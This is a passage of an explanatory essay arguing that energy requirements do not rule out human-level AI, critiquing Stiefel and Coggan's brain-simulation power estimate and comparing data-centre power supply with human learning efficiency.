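Here *f* is how many times more efficient a brain is than a computer, *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must exceed, and *s* is how far it must exceed them. The calculation uses 12 watts for a brain. It sets *G* at 8 billion, because humans achieve things together, and *s* at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

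Stiefel and Coggan took *f* from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took a supercomputer more than eight hours at 270 kilowatts. Scaled up to a human brain, the power needed is 2.7 gigawatts. They concluded that a brain is 900 million times more efficient than the simulation, then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than real time. This gives an *f* of 2.7 × 10¹³ and a power requirement of 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. A machine that had to surpass only one person would still need 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

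Stiefel and Coggan's value for *f* is four times too large, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 225 million, not 900 million. The error is small beside the other uncertainties, but it affects one of their conclusions. They accept that a less detailed copy of a brain might use a thousandth of the energy, but say this would not solve the problem. With that saving and the corrected *f*, matching one person would take 81 gigawatts. Ostrovsky reports that American AI data centres could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. This contradicts Stiefel and Coggan's claim that every reasonable set of assumptions leads to many times the power of a large industrial country.

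A more serious problem is Stiefel and Coggan's premise that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation. They compare a machine to a car and a brain to an ox, which must do the same work to pull a cart the same distance. But the value of *f* comes from simulating the ox, which can take far more work than pulling the cart. They rule out "shortcuts" by clever programming because they think a clever program isn't flexible enough to be truly intelligent. This assumes that a machine couldn't become generally intelligent without copying the brain's biology, which is the point in dispute.

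The table shows how much depends on that premise. The rows that use Carlsmith's figures assume 10¹² FLOP per joule, Sharma's figure for AI chips in real use.

| Basis for matching one brain | Power needed |
|---|---|
| Detailed simulation in real time (Stiefel and Coggan, uncorrected) | 320 trillion watts |
| Krauss's estimate | 10 trillion watts |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith gives a less than 10% chance of being too little | 1 billion watts |
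| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100,000 watts |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough | 1,000 watts |

The highest figure is more than 300 billion times the lowest. Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, repeated the conclusion of the Erasi equation in 2026 but did not narrow this range. Sandberg says anyone who wants a reassuring reason why powerful AI can't happen needs a tighter constraint than energy estimates.

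A more careful form of the argument extrapolates from the power developers use to train AI. If the power needed for the largest training runs keeps doubling every year, Ostrovsky expects it to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. By about 2036, a single run would need as much power as the whole United States now generates. The trend has to slow before then unless electricity generation grows very fast. But that would limit AGI only if AGI needs more computing than developers have available by then, and nobody knows how much it needs.

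### Whether power already limits construction

AI uses a lot of power compared with brains but little compared with the world's total energy use. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest AI data centre in operation, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, enough for 47 million human brains at 20 watts each. All the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, according to Sharma. This is 29% of the 1,420 TWh that the world's 8.1 billion human brains use in a year. Much of the work in data centres is unrelated to AI, and they used only about 0.24% of the world's energy.

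Sharma concludes that physical capacity isn't the limit, and Litowitz and colleagues think the constraint in 2024 was installing hardware. They calculate that the electricity AI used in the United States could have produced 44,500 tokens a day per person on Earth, while people used about 125 each. This is weak evidence of spare power because AI was already using that electricity. Some went to training, and some presumably went to processing users' text, which their token count may leave out.

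The immediate difficulty is getting power to the right place quickly. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have had trouble getting grid connections and have turned to generating their own power, usually from natural gas. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. One drawback is pollution from the turbines. Measurements near the company's first large data centre in Memphis showed a rise in nitrogen dioxide, which can make lung diseases worse.

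A company can also divide a training run between sites. The largest power station in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts, less than a 10-gigawatt run would need. A report listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows how a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres could share a run of that size. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several data centre campuses, according to Epoch AI's work on the power demands of training.

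Data centres could also get more from the existing grid, which has spare capacity except when demand is highest. According to Ostrovsky, if they partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. This would be technically difficult because training runs need steady power. Limits on power supply delay construction and affect where companies build, but companies have so far found ways round these limits. Electricity is a small part of their costs, so most could pay considerably more for it.

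### Learning from less data

The energy a trained model uses is weak evidence that current methods are wrong, because a busy chip uses about as much energy per word as a person speaking. The difference in energy used for learning is much larger, mostly because models train on far more data.

*Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) describes a language model trained on more than 3 billion words and cites an estimate that a child learns to speak from about a million, or 3,000 times fewer. Developers now use far more text. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 11.7 trillion words (at 0.75 words per token), which would take someone reading 200 words a minute, day and night, about 110,000 years to read.

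Suppose a child hears 16,000 words a day from birth, as many as an average person says. They will have heard 117 million by the age of 20. The table compares this with Llama, again using Sharma's figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule to estimate its training energy:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Person aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 11.7 trillion | 117 million |
| Learning energy | 11 GWh | 3.5 MWh (brain only) |
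| Energy per word | 3 joules | 108 joules |

The model used about 3,000 times as much energy as the brain in total because it learned from 100,000 times as many words. It used only a thirtieth as much energy per word. By this estimate, the model's disadvantage is the amount of data it needs, which more efficient chips would not reduce.

The comparison favors the child in some ways, because children also learn from what they see and touch, and their genes give them a start that a network with random parameters lacks. But children who are born blind learn to talk too, so sight can't account for most of the difference. The model also learns far more than a person does, including dozens of languages and much of chemistry and law. A better test would measure how much text a model needs to match a 20-year-old's knowledge, which is presumably much less than 11.7 trillion words.

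Sandberg gave examples in which machines do better than children because he measured learning time instead of data. In 2016 a network could learn to recognise objects in about a week, while a baby takes many months. Another program learned to complete analogies in 85 minutes from 1.6 billion snippets of text. These programs needed many more examples than a child does, but they learned faster because computers can go through examples so quickly.

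A method that needs a lot of data is wasteful, but it can still work. The first steam engines lost about 99% of the heat in their coal, yet they were practical for pumping water out of mines because coal was cheap there. AI developers have likewise been able to get human writing cheaply. The waste matters more as they run short of new text, a shortage that Olin-Ammentorp lists among the problems facing AI. It also matters for tasks that nobody has written much about, such as a household robot learning where one family keeps its saucepans.

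Olin-Ammentorp thinks part of the brain's advantage is that it changes only the regions involved in an experience, whereas training a language model usually adjusts all its parameters. He knows of no method for choosing which parameters to update that works well on large language models. If someone found one, a model might learn from fewer examples and use less energy on each. But a method could also save data by doing more computation on each example, as a student does by rereading a difficult page. Cutting the data a hundredfold would then cut the energy by less than a hundredfold, and we can't infer from the brain how much less.
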